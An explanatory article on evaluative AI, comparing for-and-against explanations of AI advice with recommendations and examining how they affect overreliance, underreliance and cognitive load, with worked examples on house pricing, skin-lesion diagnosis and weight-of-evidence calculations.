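# For-and-against explanations of AI advice and the cognitive load they impose

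## What a for-and-against explanation is, and how reliance on AI advice is measured

A for-and-against explanation gives an AI system's reasons for and against each option that a person is considering. In the more common design, the system recommends one option and justifies it. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI output understandable to its users, study the for-and-against format because people often accept wrong recommendations, and a fluent justification can make them more willing to do so. The drawback is that reasons for and against every option are much more to read than a justification of one, and people may stop weighing the reasons when there are too many.

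Pricing a house makes a convenient example, because Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built an experiment around it. Participants looked at six features of a house (quality of construction, age, location, fireplaces, kitchen quality and central air conditioning) and judged whether its price would be low, medium or high. Suppose a house is very well built and in a good location, but old, and the AI's answer is "high". An adviser could present that in four formats:

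- Recommendation only: "high", with no reasons.
- Recommendation with a one-sided explanation: "high", because the construction is excellent and the location is good.
- Contrastive explanation: "high" rather than "medium", because medium-priced houses are rarely this well built.
- For-and-against explanation: for each of the three prices, the features that support it and the features that count against it. Here the age of the house appears, as evidence against "high".

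For-and-against lists can be shown with or without a recommendation. Le and colleagues hid the recommendation when they showed the lists. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested evidence with a recommendation, evidence without one, and a version in which users had to click to see the evidence. The formats can also overlap in experiments. Le and colleagues showed participants who received a recommendation how strongly each feature counted for or against the recommended price, so these participants could also see some unfavourable evidence, but only about that price.

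### Why "contrastive" does not mean two-sided

A contrastive explanation is easy to mistake for a balanced one because it mentions two options. The idea comes from the philosophy of explanation. Tim Miller's review of that literature, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms "fact" for what happened and "foil" for the alternative that did not. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would account for either. A good contrastive explanation gives only what distinguishes the fact from the foil.

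When an AI system gives a contrastive explanation, the fact it explains is its own answer. It explains why "high" beats "medium" and leaves out the age of the house, which favours "medium". Miller (2023) objects in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that such explanations are a way of persuading people to accept a recommendation, because they offer evidence for the recommended option and against all the others, never the reverse. A user who suspects that "medium" is right learns why the system rejected it, but not what evidence might support it.

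The objection holds even for a carefully designed version. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, used one model to recommend an exercise and another to predict what a typical person would have chosen, then explained the difference. Unlike an ordinary one-sided explanation (which they call "unilateral"), this addresses the user's likely mistake, but it still explains why the AI's choice is better.

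The label "contrastive explanation" can be confusing because some papers use it for two-sided text. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a supporting and a refuting argument about a factual claim, shown side by side with no separate verdict from the AI. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses "contrastive dual explanation" for arguments for and against an answer that the user can see. Both are small for-and-against explanations. A true-or-false question needs only two lists of reasons, because reasons against one answer are reasons for the other. A choice among three house prices needs six lists, one for and one against each price, because an argument against "high" leaves open whether "medium" or "low" is right.

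### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to treat a machine's output as correct and to neglect information that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in an experiment with prescribing software. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people who worked without decision support, and they also acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. The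 European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act describes automation bias as a tendency to rely, or over-rely, automatically on a system's output, and calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of it.

The Act's wording conflates automation bias, a habit of mind, with overreliance, a behaviour. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means departing from it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that neither is the same as trust, since people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Overreliance does not prove automation bias either, because someone can read a bad argument with full attention, find it convincing and follow it.

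The usual measures are two fractions:

Overreliance = (wrong-advice cases in which the user's answer matches the AI's) ÷ (all wrong-advice cases)

Underreliance = (right-advice cases in which the user's answer differs from the AI's) ÷ (all right-advice cases)

Take a user who prices ten houses with an adviser that is right about six and wrong about four.

| Houses | AI's answer | User's answer | Result |
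|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | same | good advice followed |
| 1 | right | different | underreliance |
| 2 | wrong | same | overreliance |
| 1 | wrong | different, and right | error caught |
| 1 | wrong | different, and also wrong | the user's own error |

Overreliance is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Underreliance is 1 out of 6, or about 17%. The user prices six of the ten houses correctly, so accuracy is 60%.

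The last row of the table covers cases where the user is wrong but has not followed the AI, such as when the true price is low, the AI answers "high" and the user settles on "medium". This requires at least three options, because with two, if the AI is wrong, the only other answer is correct. Le and colleagues' printed formula would count such a case as overreliance, giving 75% here, although their description in words counts only answers that match the model's.

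### What accuracy leaves out

A second user prices the same ten houses with the same advice. This user gives the right price for only three of the six houses where the advice is right, but catches three of the four errors and repeats the fourth. Accuracy is again 60%. Overreliance is 25%, half the first user's rate, and underreliance is 50%, three times the first user's. Someone who compared the two users by accuracy alone would conclude that they handled the advice equally well.

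Palod and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment with high-school graduates, who judged whether the language model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One group saw the model's full reasoning trace, the text it generates before it answers. Another saw arguments for and against the answer. Both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. But readers of the two-sided text showed lower overreliance, accepting 46.9% of wrong answers against 54.0% for readers of the trace, and higher underreliance, rejecting 32.3% of right answers against 25.0%. With 25 people per group and four wrong answers per person, the seven-point difference in overreliance is about seven judgements, so these results are more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than for deciding which format is better.

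The tie in accuracy also depends on how often the model was right. Palod and colleagues chose the problems so that it was right exactly half the time, which gives both kinds of error equal weight. If the same acceptance rates held for an adviser that was right nine times in ten, readers of the trace would reach about 72% accuracy and readers of the two-sided text about 66%. If the adviser were usually wrong, readers of the two-sided text would be more accurate. A format that makes people more sceptical therefore looks better or worse depending on how often the advice in the experiment is wrong, and most experiments include far more errors than a good system would make.

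People can also rely more on both right and wrong advice without becoming more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people follow the AI's predictions more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and their decisions did not improve.

The measure that Palod and colleagues call "false trust" has a different denominator from overreliance. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, whereas overreliance is the share of wrong answers that were accepted. False trust therefore falls when the AI improves, even if users still accept every answer.

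### Agreement with an answer nobody saw

Both fractions assume that the user knew the AI's answer, but a for-and-against format without a recommendation never shows it. Researchers can still compare the user's choice with the model's hidden prediction, but Le and colleagues rightly call the result agreement rather than reliance. A match may occur because the displayed evidence pointed to that price, or because the user looked at the same six features and made the same mistake unaided. Someone choosing at random among three prices would match a wrong prediction a third of the time.

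Agreement with a hidden answer is still informative. In their experiment, the evidence about one house favoured "medium" and counted strongly against "high". All the participants who saw evidence on every price chose "medium", but the right answer was "high", so the evidence misled them even though they saw no recommendation. Still, when overreliance on a visible answer is higher than agreement with a hidden one, part of the gap may exist only because participants who couldn't see the answer had nothing to copy.

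*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that about half used overall counts like those above, which cannot distinguish users who followed the AI from users who already agreed with it. Many newer studies ask for an answer before showing the advice. They can then report relative AI reliance, which is how often users switched when they began wrong and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance, which is how often users kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. Some related measures are still called "overreliance" but divide by the number of cases in which the user and the AI initially disagreed, so two percentages with that name may not be comparable. Asking for a first answer also complicates research on explanations, because it is itself known to reduce overreliance. It is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface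 rule that makes people think before they see or accept advice.

### The Brier score

Counting matches treats a hesitant answer and a confident one alike. Some experiments therefore ask for probabilities and grade them with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. For N cases, with p the stated probability and o equal to 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

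Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Kornowicz asked participants how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income. Suppose a participant says 90% for someone who earns more than the median and 70% for someone who doesn't. The squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and their mean is 0.25. Answering 50% both times would also have scored 0.25, so the mistake at 70% cancelled the benefit of the correct judgment at 90%. Kornowicz paid no bonus for a score of 0.25 or worse, and £6 for a perfect score.

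Le and colleagues use a variant for their three prices, comparing the likelihood a participant gave with whether the participant's answer was right. Under this variant, a person who gave each price a likelihood of one third and was right a third of the time would score about 0.22, so the same score means different things in the two studies. A better score also does not show that people relied on the AI more wisely. They may have become less sure of themselves on hard cases, which is a real gain but a different one from catching the AI's errors.

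### Cognitive load and the three views

The drawback of the format is cognitive load, the demand that a task places on working memory. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* describes two sources that add up. Intrinsic load comes from the problem itself, while *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* attributes extraneous load to the way the information is presented. Some writers add a third, "germane" load, for the working memory that people devote to the problem, but others consider it redundant. Intrinsic and extraneous load both depend on how many elements a person must hold in mind together, and expertise reduces that number. The theory grew out of research on teaching, and *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* applies the same division to software. Three-dimensional modelling, for example,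 is hard in any program, while a feature such as bold text can be learnt on its own.

In the house example, weighing an old building against a good location is intrinsic load. A cluttered chart would add extraneous load. The for-and-against lists are harder to classify. They give six pieces of evidence for each of three prices, or 18 in all, while a display about one price gives six. One could argue that the other twelve are extraneous load from the presentation. One could also argue that anyone who prices the house properly has to compare the three prices anyway, and that the lists do part of that work for the user. Researchers mostly measure total load with questionnaires after the task, and the total alone does not show which argument is right.

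There are three competing views of the trade-off. Miller holds that people judge better when they receive evidence for and against the options they are considering, because a recommendation fixes their attention on one answer. The overload view, which Ibrahim and colleagues state briefly, is that people have limited time and mental capacity, and may accept a system's output unchecked when a task demands more than they can process. The third view is that users weigh the effort of checking against the value to them of a correct answer, and rely on the AI when checking isn't worth the effort. Kornowicz traces this view to work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, as do Raees and Papangelis.

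The views differ on four questions. The first is whether for-and-against explanations reduce overreliance, and how much underreliance they cause in exchange. The second is whether they raise cognitive load. The third is whether a higher load only pushes people towards automation bias or can also lead them to ignore the AI. The fourth is whether a format with less to read can keep the benefit.

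## The case for giving evidence for and against every option

Miller calls decision aids "evaluative AI" if they give evidence for and against a user's options and need not recommend any of them. He introduces the idea with two imaginary friends who have both shown excellent judgement in the past. Bluster always says which decision is right and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what the person plans to do and points out the evidence for and against that plan and any alternative, but almost never offers an opinion. Most AI advisers that give explanations work like Bluster.

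Miller objects to Bluster mainly because people fixate on its recommendation. They find reasons to accept the answer if they trust the system, or to reject it if they don't, and in both cases they fail to look closely at the other answers. Miller therefore thinks that overreliance and underreliance often have the same cause, and doubts that better justifications will fix either.

Justifications also explain the AI's output rather than the problem the user is trying to solve. When a doctor is shown why an AI reached its diagnosis, the doctor has to judge whether the AI's reasoning is sound as well as work out what is causing the patient's symptoms. Evidence for and against each possible disease bears directly on what is wrong with the patient.

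### How good decision makers test an idea

The psychology behind the proposal comes mostly from research on experts. Miller builds on the data/frame theory of Gary Klein and colleagues, in which a "frame" is a person's working idea of what is going on and "data" are the observations and inferences that bear on it. Each shapes the other. A doctor who suspects an allergic reaction (the frame) checks for a rash (data), and may start to doubt the allergy if there isn't one. In Miller's account of this work, people use intuition to pick out a few likely options, then look for evidence about each in turn. Good decision makers look for evidence against an option as well as for it.

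His strongest example is a 2003 study by Rudolph of doctors training in anaesthesiology. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The doctors who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

As Miller reports it, the study suggests that a tool should supply the evidence against whatever the user currently believes, which an ordinary justification leaves out. It gives less support to the other part of his proposal, laying out every option at once, since the open-minded residents gained little from considering everything. It is also compatible with a system that recommends an answer and then argues against it, so that the recommendation serves as the first conclusion. Miller would probably object that the user would then be testing the machine's idea and might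 lose a good one of their own. He values expert intuition and cites research on gastroenterology in which intuitive diagnosis clearly outperformed more formal hypothesis testing. The study is also limited because Rudolph compared residents who reasoned differently, and people who would not have looked for contrary evidence may not use it well when a machine supplies it.

Miller therefore emphasizes user control. In his framework, the user decides which options to examine and when, and the system responds with evidence. In his view, cognitive forcing doesn't provide this control, because a system that delays its advice still recommends an option and gives evidence only about that option.

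### The skin-lesion tools

Miller sketches an interface for diagnosing skin lesions from a magnified image and some facts about the patient. The system highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as plausible (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis) without choosing among them, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the supporting evidence is the lesion's colour, its position on the back, some scarring and occasional bleeding. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against that diagnosis. The doctor can then review the evidence on melanoma in the same way, and add any information the system lacks.

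Narrowing seven diagnoses to three gives the doctor less to read, but it is also a form of advice. If the correct diagnosis is among the four that the system plays down, the doctor may overlook it. Miller thinks the right amount of narrowing depends on the context. He suggests highlighting the options that are almost as probable as the most likely one, perhaps without showing the probabilities, because a user who saw them might fixate on the top option.

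*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) turned the sketch into a working web application, EvaSKan. The user uploads an image, selects any of the seven diagnoses, and sees which visual features support or oppose it and how strongly. One version names the features, for example "regular pigmentation". Another only numbers them, so the user has to work out what "Feature 3" means from a marked area of the image and five similar examples. With the best of three underlying image networks, the two versions that generate evidence were about as accurate as the original classifier. Their F1 scores (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) were about 81 and 79 out of 100, compared with about 80 for the original. The test set had only 140 images, however. Le and colleagues also left evaluation by medical experts to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the evidence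 helps doctors. *ContextBuddy* (2025) applies the idea to computer security. Analysts investigating an alert see evidence for and against each type of intrusion, with no recommended classification.

Miller intends this approach for decisions with medium or high stakes, for which a person is accountable, and which come up seldom enough to leave time for exploring the options. He accepts that recommendations may work better when the stakes are low, time is short or an organisation has to make decisions in bulk. In their house-pricing experiment, Le and colleagues paid online participants a few pounds to judge twelve houses, conditions quite different from those Miller describes.

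### How a system computes the evidence

A system of this kind needs a number for how strongly each observation supports or opposes each option. Both the house experiment and EvaSKan use the weight of evidence, an older statistical measure that Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted to explain machine-learning models. For an option h and an observation x, it is:

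W(h : x) = log [ P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h) ]

P(x | h) is the probability of the observation if h is true, and P(x | not h) is its probability if h is false. If the observation is equally likely either way, their ratio is 1 and the weight is zero. A positive weight supports the option and a negative weight opposes it. If fever is twice as common among patients with flu as among those without it, a fever has a weight of log 2 in favour of flu, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

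Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the weight a second meaning:

log odds of h after seeing x = log odds of h before + W(h : x)

The fever therefore doubles the odds of flu. If one patient in a hundred has flu, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2:99, so flu is still unlikely. The weight does not include how common the disease was to begin with. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people often neglect base rates when they see only a final probability, and a display can show the weight and the base rate separately.

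People may still find the quantities hard to use. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested their tool with ten machine-learning practitioners, seven struggled with prior probabilities during a tutorial of about 40 minutes. Participants could mostly answer questions about a model's predictions afterwards, but two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative feature value. A doctor or a house buyer would presumably need more help than these practitioners.

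With several observations, the simplest method is to add up the weights:

W(h) = W(h : x₁) + W(h : x₂) + … + W(h : xₙ)

The total weight of the evidence can hide the fact that some of it points the other way. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a breast tissue sample that a classifier judged malignant. The radius and area of the cells counted slightly against malignancy, but their concavity and compactness counted very strongly in favour.

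### The house example

Suppose an old house has average construction, an average location and no fireplaces, but a good kitchen and air conditioning. The weights in this table are invented and based on the assumption that the three prices are equally common.

| Feature | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of construction | −0.2 | +1.2 | −1.7 |
| Location | −0.2 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Age | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
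| Fireplaces | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Kitchen quality | 0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Central air conditioning | 0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| **Total** | **+1.2** | **+0.1** | **−2.8** |

The weight of +1.2 means that this quality of construction is about 3.3 times as likely in a medium-priced house as in other houses. It is the strongest support for any price in the table, and location adds another 0.9 to the support for "medium". An adviser that gave only the reasons in favour could make a good case for "medium", because the weights supporting it total 2.1, compared with 1.6 for "low". Including the reasons against reverses the order, because four moderate objections subtract 2.0 from "medium" while "low" loses only 0.4.

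A user who sees the separate weights can also disagree with the total. Le and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the importance the user gives to that feature. A clinician who knows that dense hair in a skin image is irrelevant to the diagnosis would multiply its weight by zero. In the table, a user who ignored the kitchen and the air conditioning would raise the total for "medium" to 1.1 and almost erase the lead of "low".

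### Why the sum is exact for two options and approximate for three

Adding the weights is exact for two options if the features are independent within each option. If houses could only be low-priced or high-priced, "not low" would mean "high", and each half of the ratio would concern one kind of house. Independence means that once we know a house's price, knowing its location doesn't help us predict its age. The probability of all six features together is then the product of six separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Real features are rarely this independent. Well-built houses probably have better kitchens even at the same price, and if so, the sum partly counts the same evidence twice.

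A third price adds a different problem, because "not medium" is now a mixture of low-priced and high-priced houses, and features that are independent within each price are not independent in the mixture. Suppose good construction occurs in 10% of low-priced houses, 50% of medium-priced houses and 90% of high-priced houses, and a good location occurs at the same rates. Good construction then occurs in half of the medium-priced houses and half of the others, so its weight for "medium" is zero. The weight of a good location is also zero, and so is the sum. But a well-built house that is not medium-priced is probably high-priced, so it probably has a good location too. The two features occur together in 41% of the houses that are not medium-priced and in only 25% of those that are, so the correct weight for the pair is log (0.25 ÷ 0.41), or about −0.5, which counts against "medium".

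The same error affects the house in the table. If its features are independent within each price, the exact totals are about 1.5 for "low", −0.3 for "medium" and −2.5 for "high", which correspond to probabilities of 69%, 27% and 4%. The approximate totals put the three prices in the right order, but with a total of +0.1, the features appear to slightly favour "medium", although they lower its probability from 33% to 27%.

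One way round this is to use the exact sum given by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, in which each feature's weight takes account of the features before it, though a feature's weight can then change with the order. A system could also compare "low" directly with "medium", so that each half of the ratio again concerns a single price. Even with exact totals, the option with the highest total is certain to be the most likely only if all the options were equally common beforehand. Le and colleagues balanced their data to make the three prices equally common. If medium-priced houses were three times as common as low-priced ones, "medium" would be a better answer than "low" for the house in the table.

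### From numbers to prose

Language models can turn a table of 18 weights, which few people would want to argue from, into a conversation. *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, by Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, describes a system that starts with a classifier's scores for every option. Several explanation methods then rate each feature between −1 and +1 for each option, and a threshold sorts the ratings into pros, cons and neutral points. The system also measures how far the methods agree, and a language model puts the result into words and adds context. In a mock conversation, the user asks why a job advertisement could be for a data scientist, and the system replies that the advertisement contains the word "data" but no words like "Python" or "R".

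Developers can also leave out the classifier and have language models write the arguments. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls this approach "LLMs as advocates". Several models supply arguments and counterarguments, and people make the decision. Differences between the models are welcome because they widen the discussion.

Text of this kind may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match how the model actually reached its answer, however fluent it is. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 answered the exam problems and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for and against each answer. V3 had no access to R1's internal computation, so its arguments were at best good guesses about it. Readers may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people shown explanations in isolation rated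 unfaithful ones as no less trustworthy than genuine ones.

Numerical weights can have a milder form of the same problem. When a classifier does not itself compute the probabilities in the formula, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate them with a second model fitted to the classifier's predictions, so the weights are only as faithful as that second model. Le and colleagues avoided this in the house experiment by choosing a simple classifier that works with those probabilities directly.

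How much faithfulness matters depends on what the user wants to know. To decide whether a lesion is melanoma, a doctor needs true statements about the lesion, and a sound argument against melanoma is useful even if it played no part in the classifier's output. A for-and-against explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful, which is harder for an explanation meant to account for the system's answer. But an unfaithful explanation won't help a doctor find out why the classifier was wrong, and a language model can produce false statements about the lesion. Prose also tends to leave out the sizes of the weights. In the table, the house's kitchen and air conditioning do support "high", and a language model could make that sound persuasive even though "high" is by far the least likely price.

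Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose computing the ranking of options from the arguments for and against them. They represent every piece of evidence and every option as a point in a network, with links for support and attack. The strength of each point depends on its starting weight and on the strengths of the points that support or attack it. In their medical example, symptoms affect diagnoses, which affect treatments. The weight of evidence, as Le and colleagues use it, cannot represent such chains because it links features directly to options. Among the treatments, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. The network produces this ranking, so an explanation taken from it is faithful by construction. A user who disputes a symptom can change its weight and see the effect on the treatments.

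That guarantee covers the calculation but not the truth of its inputs, so if a language model supplies false evidence, the network will process it as if it were true. Yin and colleagues rely on users to challenge such errors, and they call extracting arguments reliably a core bottleneck. Ranking the options also brings back some of the danger that Miller wanted to avoid, since users may fixate on the top option. Yin and colleagues present their proposal in a position paper without an experiment, and they know of only a handful of earlier attempts to put evaluative AI into practice.

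### What clinicians asked for

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of a development team in Norway that was trying to find out what kind of explanation clinicians needed. The team's model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three hospital clinicians tried it on nine infants and saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

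The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations and first asked them which kind, but the clinicians could not say. The developers then showed them bare predictions and waited for questions. The clinicians shrugged when the model agreed with them about the first infant. They were slightly worried about the second, to which the model gave a risk of 1%, and one of them asked to see what in the video the model had based this on. The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves by replaying a ten-second stretch of video until all three saw the same signs. This gave the developers the idea of graphing the predicted risk in each five-second window.

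From the third infant on, the clinicians used the graph to find suspicious moments, replayed them and judged for themselves. The hardest case was the eighth infant, for whom the model predicted a 76% risk when the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician first thought she had missed something. She rewatched the video and carried out a further assessment, in which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

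These clinicians wanted to test the output against their own judgement, as Miller would expect. But the tool gave them a single risk score, without evidence for and against different diagnoses, and they saw it after they had formed a view. The study therefore supports asking people to decide first at least as much as it supports withholding recommendations. It also shows that users can easily read their own reasoning into a system. In one stretch that the graph marked as riskier, the clinicians noticed a clenched fist and the position of a foot and compared these with what the model "sees", but the graph showed only when the predicted risk rose, not why. Sporsem and colleagues warn that such comparisons can create an illusion of understanding and lead users to trust the system too much. They studied whether clinicians would trust and use the predictions, not whether the graph improved diagnoses.

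### Whether people would use the evidence

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He describes a study in which he saw that many expert board-game players did not really engage with an AI assistant's recommendations. Explanations made little difference because the players did not engage with those either. He replies that evaluative AI gives people more control and follows the process they would naturally go through, whereas a recommendation disrupts it. He also points out that the studies in which people ignored explanations used members of the public with little at stake, and that experts making serious decisions may behave differently.

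The Norwegian clinicians' behavior gives his claim some support, since they replayed the videos without being required to. Le and colleagues' participants also mentioned the evidence more often when they saw it for all three prices, but they had to explain their answers in writing, which may have made them pay more attention than usual.

Miller's reply is less convincing for users who have already made up their minds. Someone fixated on one diagnosis can read the evidence for it and stop there, because users choose which options to examine. Miller mentions a design that would help in some of these cases, in which the user answers first and the system offers its own most likely answers only if it disagrees strongly enough. The user would then get something close to a recommendation, but later and less often. Miller also accepts that weighing evidence is more work than taking advice. When he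 described the two friends to an audience of over 100 people, only three preferred Bluster, but he expects that people in experiments will choose less work and get worse results.

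## The case that exhaustive explanations overload users

Miller accepts the premise of the overload view, writing that it is "difficult to imagine evaluative AI solutions will result in lower cognitive load", because a recommendation narrows what people have to consider to the most relevant information. He adds that a tool showing only the most likely options still leaves them with less to consider than having no tool. But someone choosing between formats could usually have a recommendation instead, so a recommendation is a more useful baseline than no tool.

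Extra load does not by itself make people defer to a machine. The overload argument gets there in four steps, and each step needs something to be true:

1. Every added option or reason gives the user more to hold in mind. This requires that the reasons have to be considered together, since people can read any number of unrelated facts one at a time.
2. Beyond some point, people stop combining the reasons into a judgement. There has to be a limit, and displays of a realistic size have to exceed it.
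3. People then use a shortcut. They could also slow down, guess or give up.
4. The shortcut leads to whatever answer the machine seems to back. For this to happen, the display has to reveal such an answer, or seem to.

### How much 18 reasons ask of a user

Cognitive load theory counts only the elements that a person has to consider together, so the 18 pieces of evidence about a house (six features for each of three prices) are not a load of 18. A list of a hundred chemical symbols is long but not complex, because a student can learn each symbol separately. The terms of an equation only make sense together, so even a short one can be demanding for a beginner.

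The load of the 18 pieces therefore depends on what the user does with them. If the display gives numerical weights, the user can keep a running total for "low", then do the same for "medium" and "high". This is tedious, but it requires remembering only a few numbers. Reasons in prose are harder to combine. "The construction is excellent" and "the house is old" have no common scale, so the user has to decide how much each matters and keep that in mind while reading about the other prices. A user who sees the weights but disagrees with some of them has a similar problem.

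Whether an exhaustive explanation overloads users also depends on what they already know. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) explain that the limits of working memory disappear for information a person has already stored in long-term memory. An estate agent may recognise a well-built old house in a good street as a familiar type, while a first-time buyer has to reconcile three separate facts. The professionals Miller has in mind may therefore have much more working memory to spare than the members of the public in most experiments.

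In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the load of an explanation directly, using charts that explain how a model prices houses. In the most detailed version, each feature has its own line graph, which can bend. They counted "visual chunks", the stretches of a line between its turning points, so a line that rises, falls and rises again has three. They also drew straight-line relationships as bars in a single chart.

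To calibrate the count, the researchers had 305 people study one of 27 versions of the charts, with 4, 8 or 12 features, after warning them that the charts would disappear before the questions. Charts with more graphs took longer to read, as the first step of the argument predicts, but the form of the graphs also mattered. A straight-line graph added about one and a half times as much to the logarithm of reading time as a bar showing the same relationship, and nearly twice as much as one segment of a curve. Readers seem to have taken in several segments of a curve at a time. Even with readers' age and recall included, the statistical model explained only about a third of the variation in reading time. The count of 18 is therefore a poor guide to load unless we also know how the display presents the evidence.

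In a second study, 398 people each saw one of three explanations: the full set of curves, plain bars, or a simplified mixture. The full curves took longest to read, and people remembered them least well. Participants' ratings of mental effort did not differ across the three explanations, averaging 5.77 on a seven-point scale. Abdul and colleagues suspect that everyone found the task demanding, which would leave little room for the full curves to score higher.

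The charts then came back on screen, and participants answered questions about how much the price would change if a feature changed. Here the full curves produced the most accurate answers and the plain bars the least accurate. So the explanation with the highest load, judged by reading time and memory, was also the most useful for reasoning. This supports the claim that more detail raises load, but these readers were clearly still using the detail. They were unusually able, since only about one in five people who attempted the study passed its chart-reading test. Less skilled readers might reach a limit sooner. Participants also did not have to accept or reject advice.

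### Whether too much detail hides mistakes

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) makes the idea of a limit testable. It proposes that each person has a cognitive bound for a given explanation, and that studying an explanation beyond this bound leaves people less accurate than learning by themselves. Support for this hypothesis requires evidence of lower accuracy, not just evidence that people find the explanation tiring or ignore part of it.

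The best-known evidence that explanatory detail can do harm comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Some participants saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw the formula behind it, for example $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The formula used either two or eight features, but everyone saw all eight features of each apartment and essentially the same predictions.

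The model did not account for the balance between bathrooms and bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the model's formula stayed closer to this excessive prediction than those who did not, even though the formula showed $350,000 per bathroom. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. The evidence was less clear for a real apartment with a less unusual layout of one bedroom and two bathrooms.

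Something other than overload could have caused the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who understood the formula made higher guesses for the strange apartment, and these may have pulled up their own estimates. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they met the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing stage. The disadvantage returned, so the guesses could not have been the whole cause. It essentially disappeared again for participants who saw a line of red text pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

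Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula seemed to overwhelm people, so that they overlooked what was odd about the apartment. However, they did not measure load, and too much information is a doubtful explanation because the fourth experiment used only the formula with two features.

Two extra numbers are unlikely to overload anyone's working memory, and in the earlier experiments the number of features made little difference to how well people corrected the model's mistakes. Distraction may be a better explanation, since the formula drew attention to the model's arithmetic and away from the apartment. A red warning would help with distraction as well as overload.

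The formula with eight features fits the idea of overload better. On ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, the people who saw it were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate price estimates, a pattern Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not predicted. But these participants also strayed furthest from the model's predictions, which were more accurate than their own estimates. If this was overload, it led people to rely on the model too little, whereas the last step of the argument is that overload leads them to rely on it too much. Experiments that vary load directly are needed to establish whether it increases or decreases reliance.

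One study suggests that organisation matters more than the difficulty of the material. In *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 34 finance professionals valued a company with help from GPT-4o, a language model since overtaken by newer ones. The researchers estimated cognitive load from the transcripts, using signs such as jumps between topics. Both extraneous load, which comes from how material is presented, and intrinsic load, which comes from its difficulty, were associated with lower-quality work, but the association was about three times as strong for extraneous load. The strongest predictor of decline was the model switching tasks unprompted. These are correlations, and people who were already struggling may have had more muddled conversations. Still, they give some reason to think that 18 well-ordered reasons could be easier to use than six scattered through a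 long chat.

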